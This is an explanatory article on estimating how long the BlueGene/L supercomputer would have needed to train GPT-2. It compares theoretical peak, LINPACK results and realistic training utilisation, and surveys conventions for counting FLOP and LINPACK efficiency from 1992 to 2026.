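# Peak and achieved performance in estimates of how long past supercomputers would take to train AI models

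## The question and the quantities behind it

People who study the history and future of AI sometimes ask how long a past supercomputer would have needed to train a modern AI model. *Why Didn't We Get GPT-2 in 2005?*, a 2023 post by the blogger dynomight, estimates that BlueGene/L would have needed about 41 days to train GPT-2. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by predicting what comes next. BlueGene/L was a supercomputer with 131,072 processor cores that IBM and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed together and installed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It ranked first in the *November 2005* list of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, and was then the only system to have passed 100 trillion operations per second. The estimate uses the speed at which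 BlueGene/L ran a benchmark, and a training run might have been a good deal slower.

Forecasters care about such estimates because they bear on whether hardware or ideas held AI back, and on how much unused computing power can build up before somebody finds a method that uses it. In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts uses the term for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimated that 16 million graphics processors from 2012 could have trained a model as big as GPT-4 in three months. But the effects of hardware and ideas are hard to separate, because the benefit of an idea can depend on how much computation is available. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that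 the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, over the older LSTM design grows with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation in their smaller experiments and, by extrapolation, about 77 times less at the scale of 2017.

### Work and speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. It measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a speed, and a TFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s. (In print, "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" can stand for either, so it pays to check the units.)

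A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, even where a chip does both in a single instruction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts this way in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* because chip makers usually state their peak speeds that way. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* use the term flop/s only for 64-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database of AI models, counts an operation as one FLOP however many bits the numbers have. A FLOP in a supercomputer ranking can therefore require more of the hardware than a FLOP in a training estimate.

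Three different speeds could serve as the divisor in the BlueGene/L calculation:

- The theoretical peak is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. For BlueGene/L it was 367 TFLOP/s.
- The LINPACK result is the highest speed a machine has reached on LINPACK, the benchmark behind the TOP500 list, which times the solution of a large dense system of linear equations. BlueGene/L reached 280.6 TFLOP/s.
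- The training speed is the rate at which a real training run gets through the operations that the model requires. Nobody has measured it for GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, so any figure for it is an inference.

### How much work a training run takes

Training compute is the total number of FLOP needed to train a model. Counting it takes a little knowledge of what happens inside.

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, reports that the largest version has 1,542 million parameters and 48 layers that process the text in sequence. The training text came from slightly over 8 million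 web documents and took up 40 GB. During training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. The program compares the predictions with the actual text and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Each update used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens in total.

The model makes its predictions in the forward pass. Each token enters a layer as a list of 1,600 numbers, and the layer turns it into a new list, mostly by multiplying every input number by a parameter and adding up the products. Each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The program handles many tokens together, so their lists form a matrix. The layer's parameters form another matrix, and the step amounts to multiplying the two. These matrices are dense, meaning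 that hardly any entries are zero, so the program can skip few calculations.

The backward pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, working from the last layer to the first. The program makes two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that they can be adjusted. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the preceding layer's calculations. Both are matrix multiplications, and Epoch AI estimates that each takes roughly as many FLOP as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token. Adjusting the parameters adds little because it happens once per update, not once per token.

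Forward and backward passes together come to 6N, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this as their estimate of the work per token. Over a whole run it gives:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Here a token counts each time the training run processes it. For GPT-2, the rule gives about 9.3 billion FLOP per token and 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per update.

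The rule omits attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens of a passage with one another. The computation this takes grows with the length of the passage. For GPT-2, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives about 0.16 billion FLOP per token for attention in the forward pass, compared with 3.1 billion for the parameters, so the omission is around 5%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares the rule with a fuller count for six model sizes. The fuller count was 1.03 times the rule's figure for a model of 1.6 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's size, and between 0.99 and 1.10 times across all six.

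The number of tokens is far less certain. Radford and colleagues did not state how many times the run went over its text. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, assumed 28 billion tokens by comparison with the training data of GPT-3, the next model in the series. The rule then gives 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. dynomight weighed several estimates and chose a round 10²¹ FLOP, equivalent to about 108 billion tokens, or nearly four passes over 28 billion. The worked example below uses 10²¹ FLOP. With the lower figure, all its training times would be about a quarter as long.

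### From work to calendar time

There is another way to estimate training compute, which helps when a developer has described its hardware but not its model:

**training compute = chips × time × theoretical peak per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the FLOP/s that a training run usefully performs, divided by the hardware's theoretical peak. Epoch AI uses it to estimate the training compute of iGPT-L, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days of training, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The chip's peak is 125 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so with an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because this method usually involves guessing the utilisation. It gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs.

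For an old supercomputer, the work is the known quantity and the time is the unknown one, so the hardware method has to run backwards:

**calendar time = training compute / (theoretical peak × utilisation × availability)**

Researchers usually abbreviate utilisation as MFU, for model FLOPs utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times the FLOP that each token requires, divided by the peak for the number format in use. Some programs discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. MFU excludes this repeated arithmetic because it isn't part of the FLOP that each token requires.

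Utilisation stays below 100% even though nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, analysed the training of one layer of BERT, a transformer of about the same age as GPT-2, on V100 chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.80% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. The remaining 0.2% of the FLOP, which rescale numbers or process them one by one, took the other 39%, because these steps do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. The V100 has special circuits for matrix multiplication that speed up only that part of the work. A machine with slower arithmetic relative to its memory would probably spend a smaller share of its time on the other steps, so the 39% figure does not apply to BlueGene/L.

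Availability is the share of calendar time in which a long run makes progress that it keeps. A run that crashes loses the work done since its last save and needs time to restart. In practice, availability overlaps slightly with utilisation. In the main training phase that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, Nvidia B300 chips reached 21% utilisation in steady state and 18% on average, including the slow steps after restarts. That average covers only executed steps, so any idle hours would be an additional loss. Both figures are well below the range that Epoch AI calls typical, which is a reason not to treat 30% as a floor.

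With 10²¹ FLOP and an availability of 1, meaning that BlueGene/L never fails, the formula gives these times:

| Speed | TFLOP/s | Share of peak | Time per update | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 367 | 100% | 13 seconds | 32 days |
| LINPACK result | 280.6 | 76% | 17 seconds | 41 days |
| Training at an assumed 30% utilisation | 110 | 30% | 44 seconds | 105 days |

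An availability of 0.8 would stretch the 105 days to 131.

The longest time in the table is 3.3 times the shortest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a factor of 3.3 equals about nine months of growth. That difference is small enough for a forecaster who wants to know in which decade GPT-2 became feasible, but too large for someone asking whether a laboratory would have given up its main machine for the whole run, which could mean one month or three and a half.

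Using the LINPACK result means assuming 76% utilisation, far above what Epoch AI regards as typical for large training runs. The 30% figure comes from modern AI chips and is only a placeholder for BlueGene/L. The older machine's utilisation might have been higher if its memory kept pace with its slower processors, or lower because its 131,072 cores would have had to share the 524,288 tokens of each update, or four tokens per core. The following sections examine which divisor is justified, starting with what the 367 TFLOP/s figure represents.

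## What a theoretical peak figure says

A theoretical peak comes from a specification sheet, and nobody has to run a program to find it. TOP500 calls it a "paper computation". The trade journal Microprocessor Report (2004) worked out BlueGene/L's peak before IBM had even finished building the machine. The formula is short:

**theoretical peak = processors × clock rate × FLOP per cycle**

A processor works in short, equal steps called cycles, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second. The last term is the largest number of FLOP that one processor can complete in a cycle.

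BlueGene/L's 131,072 cores sat in pairs on 65,536 chips. According to Gara, Blumrich and colleagues (2005), in *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, IBM's own description of the design, the cores ran at 700 MHz (700 million cycles per second) and could each complete two fused multiply-adds per cycle. Each of these is a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, so two of them make four FLOP:

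131,072 cores × 0.7 billion cycles per second × 4 FLOP per cycle = 367 TFLOP/s

The same calculation works for a modern AI chip, such as AMD's MI355X from 2025. AMD lists 256 compute units, which take the place of cores here, and a top clock rate of 2.4 GHz. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X*, each unit can do 8,192 FLOP per cycle with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the three gives 5,033 TFLOP/s, which matches AMD's published figure. This one chip's theoretical peak is almost 14 times that of the whole BlueGene/L, though with much less precise numbers.

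### What the calculation leaves out

The machine would run at 367 TFLOP/s only if every core started two fused multiply-adds in every cycle of the run, with their inputs always ready. The formula leaves out time spent fetching those inputs from memory or waiting for a message from another core. A lecture slide on the software repository Netlib, *Theoretical Peak Performance*, defines the peak as "the fastest a machine can run without software or data".

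Even without memory limits, BlueGene/L could lose a factor of two in several ways. A program that only added performed one FLOP in an instruction slot that could have performed two. Each core also had two arithmetic pipelines, but Gara and colleagues explain that ordinary instructions used only one. Using both required special paired instructions, which the compiler had to support. A program that did only additions on one pipeline could therefore never exceed 92 TFLOP/s on the full machine, a quarter of the peak.

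The two cores on each chip could both compute, or one could compute while the other handled messages, which would halve the theoretical peak to about 184 TFLOP/s. Gara and colleagues saw no hardware obstacle to computing on both cores when a program's messages were simple. Whether the messages in training are simple depends on how a programmer divides up the model.

Training suits this hardware better than many programs do, because nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiply-adds. Programmers can also usually store neighbouring numbers in a matrix consecutively in memory. On BlueGene/L, the paired instructions got the full memory bandwidth only from numbers stored this way (IBM, 2005).

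A chip can reach its peak only if memory supplies numbers fast enough. Microprocessor Report lists 5.5 GB/s of bandwidth to main memory for each chip. A 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so the chip could fetch about 0.7 billion numbers per second, while its two cores had a combined peak of 5.6 billion FLOP/s. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip would have to use each fetched number in about eight FLOP. Caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, help by storing numbers for reuse. But according to Netlib's description of the machine, the bandwidth between each core and its second-level cache was half of what the two arithmetic pipelines needed.

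Gara and colleagues at IBM considered adding more parallel arithmetic units to each core but decided against it, because the memory system and the programs they had in mind would have left most of the extra units unused. Doubling the number of units would still have doubled the theoretical peak on the specification sheet.

### How number format changes the peak

A circuit that multiplies short numbers takes up less space than one that multiplies long numbers, so designers can fit more of them on a chip, which raises the FLOP per cycle in the formula. The number in a format's name is its length in bits, so FP64 numbers have 64 bits and FP16 numbers have 16. The peaks for the MI355X below come from AMD, and the FLOP per cycle are calculated from them.

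| Format | MI355X: FLOP per cycle per compute unit | MI355X: peak in TFLOP/s | BlueGene/L: FLOP per cycle per core | BlueGene/L: peak in TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 128 | 78.6 | 4 | 367 |
| FP32 | 256 | 157.3 | 4 | 367 |
| FP16 | 4,096 | 2,517 | – | – |
| FP8 | 8,192 | 5,033 | – | – |

BlueGene/L did arithmetic no faster on shorter numbers. Gara and colleagues give the same peak of 2.8 billion FLOP/s per core for FP32 and FP64, and their specification lists no shorter format. Microprocessor Report expected most programs to use 64-bit arithmetic for this reason. FP32 could still have brought a training run closer to the peak, because FP32 numbers take up half as much memory as FP64 numbers and take half as long to move.

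BlueGene/L's 64-bit figure in the TOP500 list also applies to training, but a recent chip's 64-bit figure doesn't, because most large training runs do the bulk of their arithmetic in 16-bit or shorter numbers. The MI355X's FP16 peak, for example, is 32 times its FP64 peak. Matching BlueGene/L's peak would take between four and five of these chips in FP64, but in FP16 a single chip has the peak of almost seven BlueGene/Ls.

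The gap can be far wider than that. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72 are racks of 72 AI chips, and both have a 16-bit peak of 180,000 TFLOP/s. In FP64, Nvidia lists 2,880 TFLOP/s for the older rack but only 100 TFLOP/s for the newer one, so the ratio of the 16-bit peak to the FP64 peak rose from about 60 to 1,800. Anyone judging training speed by FP64 peaks would conclude that the newer rack was 29 times slower.

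### Conventions that change a published peak

Peak figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of two depending on how operations are counted. One cause is the fused multiply-add, which is usually counted as two FLOP. *Overview of the IBM Blue Gene/P Project*, which describes BlueGene/L's successor, counts it this way, giving that machine's chip a peak of 16 FLOP per cycle, or 13.6 billion FLOP/s at 850 MHz. Counting each multiply-add as one operation would give 6.8 billion FLOP/s.

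Either count works if everyone uses the same one. But Epoch AI warns that some profilers, programs that measure a model's computation, count a multiply-add as one operation. Dividing such a profiler's count by a manufacturer's peak, which counts a multiply-add as two, gives half the correct training time. The 32 days for GPT-2 at BlueGene/L's peak would become 16.

Sparsity is a more recent source of confusion. Some AI chips can skip part of a matrix multiplication when half the entries of one matrix are zero in a regular pattern, and manufacturers quote a peak that includes the skipped operations. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 gives both FP16 figures for the earlier A100 (2020): 312 TFLOP/s for ordinary matrices and 624 with sparsity. The H100's own datasheet gives only the peak with sparsity, 1,979 TFLOP/s, marked with an asterisk. Its ordinary peak is about 990 TFLOP/s.

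Epoch AI regards the higher figure as relevant only to running finished models. The matrices in ordinary training are dense, so an estimate of training time should use the lower figure. For the two racks above, Nvidia's specifications list 360 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the comparison uses half of that, 180. Halving isn't always right. In 4-bit arithmetic, the GB300 rack has a peak of 1,440 PFLOP/s with sparsity and, according to the cloud provider Verda, 1,080 without it.

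The peak figure should also be for the same unit being counted, whether a core, a chip or a card. Epoch AI's written formula multiplies the number of "cores" by the peak, but its worked example counts whole chips, and an H100 has thousands of cores. Google's second- and third-generation TPUs, its own AI chips, have two cores each, so multiplying the number of cores by the peak of a chip gives double the correct peak. The same problem can arise with cards. Nvidia (2023) listed the H100 NVL at 68 TFLOP/s in FP64, apparently for two cards sold as a pair, while a later table in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* lists 30.

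Even a single manufacturer can change the unit it counts. AMD counts 256 compute units in the MI355X, but in its successor, the MI455X, it counts 256 "work group processors" instead, as Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* points out. On AMD's consumer chips, one work group processor equals two compute units.

The last convention is which clock rate to use in the formula, since modern processors speed up and slow down as they run. Makers of AI chips tend to use the boost clock, the highest rate, rather than the base clock. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA H100 Full Specs* lists one version of the H100 with 14,592 FP32 cores, a base clock of 1.06 GHz and a boost clock of 1.75 GHz. The boost clock gives the advertised FP32 peak of 51 TFLOP/s, while the base clock would give 31. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* describes another version whose published FP32 peak rose from 60 to 67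 TFLOP/s when the expected clock went from 1.775 to 1.982 GHz, with no change in the number of cores.

Verda says that power limits keep such chips from holding their highest clock rate. A training run can therefore fall short of 100% utilisation even if every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle, because the chip runs fewer cycles per second than the number used in the formula.

For ordinary processors, the listed peak can instead be too low. TOP500 (2026) notes in its June 2026 list that it calculates peaks from the CPU's advertised clock rate, and it advises readers who work out efficiency to allow for Turbo, a temporary higher rate. An example of the calculation is the peak listed for LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in that list and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its peak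 of 2,736 PFLOP/s equals 13,789,440 cores × 1.55 GHz × 128 FLOP per cycle. Its LINPACK result of 2,198 PFLOP/s is 80% of that.

If the processors had run at, say, 1.7 GHz during the benchmark, the peak at that rate would have been about 3,000 PFLOP/s and the efficiency 73%. With a large enough boost over the clock rate used to calculate the peak, a machine could even appear to exceed 100%. Calculating the peak from a different clock rate changes the efficiency but not the LINPACK result, which is measured. This is a reason for caution when using one machine's efficiency to estimate another's speed.

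The 367 TFLOP/s peak for BlueGene/L can be used in a training estimate without adjustment. Gara and colleagues specify a single clock rate, the figure of four FLOP per cycle counts each multiply-add as two operations, and the peak includes no allowance for sparsity.

### What a peak can prove

Dividing training compute by peak performance gives a lower bound on training time, so GPT-2 would have taken at least 32 days on BlueGene/L. This kind of bound is most useful for showing that a machine was too slow. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. BlueGene/L would have needed 27 years at its peak, so it could not have trained GPT-3 in a useful time at any level of utilisation.

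The bound depends on the algorithm the training program uses. Strassen's algorithm multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary method, and TOP500 forbids it in LINPACK runs because it would distort the measured speed. A training program that used it could in principle finish sooner than a bound based on the ordinary operation count allows. A bound based on an advertised clock rate can also be too long if the processors run faster than advertised.

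A theoretical peak gives no upper bound on training time. At 3% utilisation, BlueGene/L would take almost three years to train GPT-2, though its specified peak would still be 367 TFLOP/s. The peak also doesn't show whether the model fits in memory. Each BlueGene/L chip had 512 MB of memory, while GPT-2's parameters alone take up 6.2 GB in FP32. At least 13 chips would have to share one copy of the model and pass intermediate results between them, and the peak formula leaves out the time this communication takes.

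## What LINPACK measures and how close it comes to peak

The LINPACK benchmark measures a computer's speed instead of calculating it on paper. Operators time the machine as it solves a large system of equations, then divide the number of operations by the time taken. LINPACK itself is a library of programs for solving equations, written by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra and three others. Its 1979 users' guide had an appendix on how fast 23 computers solved 100 equations. Readers could use the appendix to estimate times for their own problems, but nobody designed the benchmark to rank supercomputers. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002), in *The LINPACK Benchmark*, call it "in some sense, an accident". The table later grew to more than 1,300 systems, "more as a hobby than anything else". Strohmaier (2021), in *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*, dates the first report to 1977, with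 machines ranging from the Cray 1 supercomputer to the much smaller DEC PDP-10.

The first TOP500 list came later, in 1993, and was meant as a one-off for a small meeting in Mannheim, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that the organisers picked LINPACK because many people already used it and figures existed for almost every relevant machine. Those are good reasons to base a ranking on LINPACK, but they don't make it representative of other programs.

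### From 100 equations to millions

The 100-equation test had a strict rule. Nobody could change the program, not even its comments, so only the compiler could make it faster. Dongarra later added a test with 1,000 equations that allowed any program, and then one that also allowed any number of equations, which is the version TOP500 uses. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, lists results for all three on a 16-processor Cray C90 with a peak of 15.2 GFLOP/s (billions of FLOP per second):

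| Equations | What operators could change | Speed in GFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Compiler settings only | 0.48 | 3% |
| 1,000 | The program | 9.7 | 64% |
| 10,000 | The program and the number of equations | 13.7 | 90% |

The highest speed is 29 times the lowest on the same hardware, partly because 100 equations are too few to keep 16 processors busy. But single processors also fell well short of peak. Dongarra and colleagues give 100-equation results for eight processors sold around 2000, ranging from 11% to 46% of peak.

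Compilers also made a large difference. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* lists the Cray 1 as solving 100 equations at 3.4 MFLOP/s (millions of FLOP per second) in 1979 and 12 MFLOP/s in 1983. By 1993 Dongarra had a result of 27 MFLOP/s for the Cray 1S, a later version with the same clock rate. Peak was 160 MFLOP/s, so the share of peak rose from about 2% to 17%, and better compilers probably explain most of the increase. With 1,000 equations and a hand-tuned program, the Cray 1S reached 110 MFLOP/s.

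Machines with hundreds of processors did worst on small problems. The Intel Delta, with 512 processors and a peak of about 20 GFLOP/s, took 1.5 seconds to solve 1,000 equations, a rate of 0.45 GFLOP/s, or 2% of peak. With 25,000 equations it reached 13.9 GFLOP/s, nearly 70% of peak. A LINPACK figure for a machine of that period is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it comes from.

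### How the program solves the equations

Many sites run HPL, a free program that generates N linear equations in N unknowns with random coefficients and solves them. The equations can be written as Ax = b, where A is the N-by-N matrix of coefficients, x holds the unknowns and b holds the right-hand sides. HPL solves for x using Gaussian elimination. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from the others to remove the first unknown from them. It then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from the equations after it, and continues until the last equation contains only one unknown.

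The program stores the multiples in a lower triangular matrix L and the remaining coefficients in an upper triangular matrix U. Multiplying L by U gives back A, apart from the order of its rows, so the method is called LU factorisation. Before each elimination, the program finds the largest entry in the column and moves its row to the top. This step, called partial pivoting, avoids dividing by a number close to zero, which would magnify rounding errors.

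Removing unknown number k changes about (N − k)² numbers, with one multiplication and one addition for each. Adding these up over all the unknowns gives:

**LINPACK work ≈ (2/3) × N³ FLOP**

The rules add a small term of 2N² and fix the total operation count whatever method a site uses, so sites measure only the time.

HPL could remove one unknown at a time, as the original program did, but it would then have to go through the whole remaining matrix in memory for each unknown. Instead it works on strips of several columns. Netlib recommends a width of 32 to 256. The program cuts the matrix into square blocks and deals them out like cards to a grid of processors, so that every processor still has work as the unsolved part shrinks. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes the loop:

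1. One column of the processor grid eliminates the unknowns in the leftmost strip, including the search for the largest entries.
2. These processors send the finished strip to the rest of the grid.
3. All the processors swap the affected rows and calculate the matching horizontal strip of U. They multiply the vertical strip by the horizontal one and subtract the product from the rest of the matrix.
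4. The program starts again on the rest of the matrix, which is now smaller by the width of the strip.

Most processors would be idle while one column of the grid works on a strip, so HPL can start the next strip before the other processors have finished subtracting. At the end, it solves for the unknowns from last to first. It then regenerates the original equations and checks that the solution fits them to 64-bit accuracy.

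Nearly all the arithmetic in LINPACK is the multiplication of strips. Based on the operation counts in Netlib's *HPL Scalability Analysis*, the rest of the factorisation comes to about N² times the strip width. For the problem BlueGene/L solved, with strips 256 columns wide, that is 0.02% of the total. Training is also mostly matrix multiplication, which made up 99.8% of the FLOP in the BERT layer that Ivanov and colleagues analysed.

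Working in strips also solves the memory problem. The original LINPACK program fetched a number, did one multiplication and one addition with it, and wrote the result back. A BlueGene/L chip needed about eight FLOP per number fetched from main memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a program that did only two could have run at no more than a quarter of peak on large matrices. With strips 128 columns wide, the chip does 256 FLOP on each number of the remaining matrix before writing it back.

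### Why bigger problems run faster

A matrix of N² numbers takes (2/3)N³ FLOP, so the work per number grows with N. Netlib estimates the running time on a grid of P rows and Q columns of processors roughly as follows:

**time ≈ (2/3) × N³ × γ / (P × Q) + N² × β × (3P + Q) / (2 × P × Q) + start-up time of messages**

Here γ is the time one processor needs for one FLOP in a matrix multiplication, and β is the time it needs to send one number to another processor. Doubling N multiplies the arithmetic by eight, the data to send by four and the start-up time by two, so communication takes up a smaller share of the run. For very large N, the speed approaches the number of processors times the speed of matrix multiplication on a single processor.

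Dongarra and colleagues measured how the number of equations affected the speed of a cluster of 64 Compaq processors. The cluster ran at 26 GFLOP/s with 5,000 equations, 45 with 10,000, 61 with 25,000 and 67.5 with 53,000.

N-half is the number of equations a machine needs in a problem to reach half its LINPACK result. For the Compaq cluster it was 5,700. The NEC SX-3/44, a Japanese supercomputer with four powerful processors, needed only 832 equations, which it could solve in about 0.04 seconds. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine that led the TOP500 from 2002 to 2004, had more than 5,000 processors and an N-half of 266,240. Calculated from the operation count, a problem of that size would have taken it 12 minutes at half its LINPACK speed.

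Operators who want a high result therefore make N as large as the memory allows. Netlib suggests a matrix that takes up about 80% of memory, leaving the rest for the operating system and other data. With a larger matrix, the machine may start moving data to disk, which slows it down. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) states that LineShine, the current leader, solved 37,647,359 equations. That matrix takes up 11.3 PB of the machine's roughly 13 PB of memory, only 1.5 PB of which is fast. LineShine still reached 80% of its peak because LINPACK reuses each number so often that slow memory has little effect on its speed. A program that reuses numbers less often would slow down more.

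The memory of a machine usually grows with the number of processors, so larger machines solve larger problems. Netlib shows that if memory use per processor stays constant, the share of time spent sending data stays constant too, and efficiency declines only slowly because of message start-ups. The BlueGene machines in the November 2005 ranking fit this well. These are the figures in Parallel.ru's *Top500* (2005), a copy of the full list, with efficiencies calculated from them:

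| Processor cores | Equations | LINPACK result in TFLOP/s | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 233,471 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 8,192 | 442,367 | 18.2 | 79% |
| 40,960 | 983,039 | 91.3 | 80% |
| 131,072 | 1,769,471 | 280.6 | 76% |

The full machine used 64 times as many cores, and its share of peak performance was only six percentage points lower. But it was also solving a larger problem, which took 435 times as much arithmetic. A training run can't be enlarged to the same extent, since GPT-2 stays the same size however many processors work on it.

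### The 280.6 TFLOP/s run on BlueGene/L

The last row of the table contains enough information to reconstruct the run:

- **Memory:** 1,769,471² numbers of eight bytes each take up 25 TB. With 512 MB per chip the machine had about 35 TB, so the matrix filled 71% of it.
- **Work:** (2/3) × 1,769,471³ is 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- **Time:** Dividing the work by 280.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s gives about 13,200 seconds, or 3.7 hours.

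The machine fell 24% short of its peak in this run. IBM's *Blue Gene/L Supercomputer Overview* (2004) reports that a single chip, running at 500 MHz instead of the final 700 MHz, reached 92.3% of its peak in matrix multiplication with both cores computing. If the finished chips did as well, about eight percentage points of the shortfall came from losses inside each chip, and the other 16 came from sending data, waiting for other processors and running steps that don't parallelise well.

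Tuning raised the results over time. By November 2004, IBM had reached 79.1% of peak on 1,024 chips of the final design. A year later, machines of that size were in the ranking at 82%. Over the same period, the Livermore installation reached 70.7 TFLOP/s at a quarter of its final size, 136.8 at half and 280.6 when complete, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. These are 77%, 75% and 76% of peak. Netlib's formula would predict a small decline from half to full size rather than this slight rise, so the operators had probably improved the software or its settings.

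A LINPACK run of 3.7 hours is no evidence of how reliably a machine would run for weeks. Training GPT-2 with 10²¹ FLOP would take as much arithmetic as 271 of these runs. If BlueGene/L had broken down every two days on average, a LINPACK run would still have finished without a breakdown more than nine times out of ten. After a failure, the operators could have tried again without lowering the result, because the ranking uses the best run. Over the 41 days of dynomight's estimate, however, the machine would have broken down about 20 times. An estimate based on the LINPACK result therefore has to include availability as a separate factor.

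### Efficiency from 1992 to 2026

The table below gives LINPACK efficiency for thirteen prominent machines. The year shown is that of the list or report, and some of the machines are older. The figures for the first two machines come from Netlib and Dongarra, those for 2005 from TOP500, those for 2008 to 2012 from the rankings of those years, and the last five from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten.

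| Machine | Year | LINPACK result in TFLOP/s | Peak in TFLOP/s | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC SX-3/44 | 1992 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 91% |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 | 1993 | 0.060 | 0.131 | 46% |
| Earth Simulator | 2005 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 88% |
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | 280.6 | 367 | 76% |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1,026 | 1,376 | 75% |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | 2,566 | 4,701 | 55% |
| K computer | 2011 | 10,510 | 11,280 | 93% |
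| Sequoia | 2012 | 16,325 | 20,133 | 81% |
| Fugaku | 2026 | 442,010 | 537,210 | 82% |
| Frontier | 2026 | 1,353,000 | 2,055,720 | 66% |
| Aurora | 2026 | 1,012,000 | 1,980,010 | 51% |
| El Capitan | 2026 | 1,809,000 | 2,821,100 | 64% |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2,198,400 | 2,735,820 | 80% |

Efficiency shows no steady trend over these 34 years. An estimate of 75% of peak would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the LINPACK result for every machine here.

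Accelerators, which are separate chips such as graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic, explain part of the spread. Tianhe-1A, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan all use them, and all reach 66% of peak or less. In Netlib's formula, a faster processor has a smaller γ, while β depends on the network. If the arithmetic gets ten times faster and the network doesn't, communication takes up a larger share of the time. These machines have a higher machine balance, meaning they can do more arithmetic for each number that memory or the network can deliver.

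The same thing can happen within an ordinary processor. Dongarra and colleagues found that IBM's 375 MHz Power3 solved 1,000 equations at 80% of its peak, while its 1,300 MHz successor, the Power4, reached 55%. They attributed the general decline partly to caches too small for the faster clock and partly to software that hadn't caught up with the hardware.

But some machines with accelerators have high efficiency. Roadrunner reached 75%, and JUPITER, a German machine with Nvidia accelerators, is at 82% in the 2026 list. Some of the low efficiencies are also due more to the listed peak than to LINPACK performance. Frontier and HPC6, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni, have the same models of AMD processor and accelerator and the same network. Their LINPACK results per core are almost equal, at 149 and 152 GFLOP/s. But the list's peak per core is 227 GFLOP/s for Frontier and 193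 for HPC6, so their efficiencies are 66% and 79%. With HPC6's peak per core, Frontier would be at 77%. The two peaks were probably calculated with different clock rates.

**The network** matters most in clusters of ordinary servers. The November 2005 list included two clusters of Dell servers of similar size, both with 3.6 GHz processors. The one with InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers, reached 83% of peak, while the one with Gigabit Ethernet, a common office network, reached 60%. The SX-3 needed no such network because its four processors shared one memory.

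Memory limits how far operators can raise N. The CM-5's largest problem, 52,224 equations, was only about twice its N-half, so its speed was probably still rising when the memory was full. The Earth Simulator's largest problem was four times its N-half, and the SX-3/44's was seven times.

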